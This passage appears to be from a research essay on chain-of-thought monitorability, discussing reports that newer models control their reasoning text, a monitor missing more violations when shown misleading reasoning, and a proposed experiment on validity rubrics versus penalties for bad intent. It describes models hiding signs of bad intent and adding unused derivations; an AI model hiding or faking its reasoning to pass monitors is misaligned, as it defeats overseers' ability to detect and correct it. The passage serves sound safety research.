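Newer models are harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Astra has more control over its reasoning text and is less likely to include incriminating information. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

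Models may become harder to monitor even if nobody scores their steps, so this decline isn't evidence against step rewards in particular. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture increased models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning. It also found that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data could increase their ability to control what the reasoning contains. Both abilities are indirect measures of how hard a model is to monitor.

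More reasoning text doesn't always help a monitor either. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), describes a simulation by the AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the records with violations when given only the actions, and 51% when also given the full reasoning. OpenAI's published account gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the difference. Plausible explanations may have misled the monitor, which could also happen to a judge that scores steps.

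Training on reasoning can also make the reasoning more informative. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward reasoning for its mutual information with the model's output, meaning how much the reasoning helps to predict that output. The method uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative through earlier training, the method restored most or all of the lost monitorability. In other models, it made unsafe behaviour easier to predict. The effect of training on reasoning therefore depends on what the reward measures.

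### Testing validity and monitorability together

Penalising signs of bad intent in a model's reasoning creates a different incentive from rewarding valid mathematics. If the bad behaviour still earns a reward, the model gains by continuing it and removing the signs. A valid derivation, by contrast, is usually a good way to find the answer, and a model that can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning would gain little by hiding it.

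The two incentives become more alike when the model already has the answer. It can then earn the outcome reward by recalling the answer and the rubric reward by adding a derivation it didn't use. So neither OpenAI's 2025 finding nor the decline in miracle steps shows whether validity rubrics make reasoning harder to monitor.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by training copies of one model with an outcome reward alone, with an added validity rubric, or with an added penalty for signs of bad intent. They could then test each copy several times during training. They would need to measure how valid its steps are, how much inserted errors change its answers, and how well a monitor detects shortcuts. The problems should cover a range of difficulty, since models depend more on written reasoning when they can't solve a problem without it.

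A correct hint would be a useful shortcut to test, because the model can use it and still write a valid derivation. Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time without the hint and 70% with it. About 71% of its right answers with the hint (50/70) then depend on it. If the rubric made derivations more valid but the monitor recognised fewer of these hint-dependent answers, the rubric would have improved the text but made reliance on the hint harder to detect. If both measures rose, and errors inserted into the reasoning changed the answer more often, the model would probably be relying more on what it writes.

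Such a test needs many samples. Guan and colleagues run each problem 30 times with an intervention, such as a hint, and 30 times without it. In one of their tests, monitorability appeared to fall late in training, but by then the model had almost stopped showing the behaviour, and most of the remaining cases were due to chance. They now use 60% of the samples to decide whether the intervention had an effect and measure monitorability on the rest. A rubric that discourages shortcuts could produce the same false decline, so this precaution would matter here.
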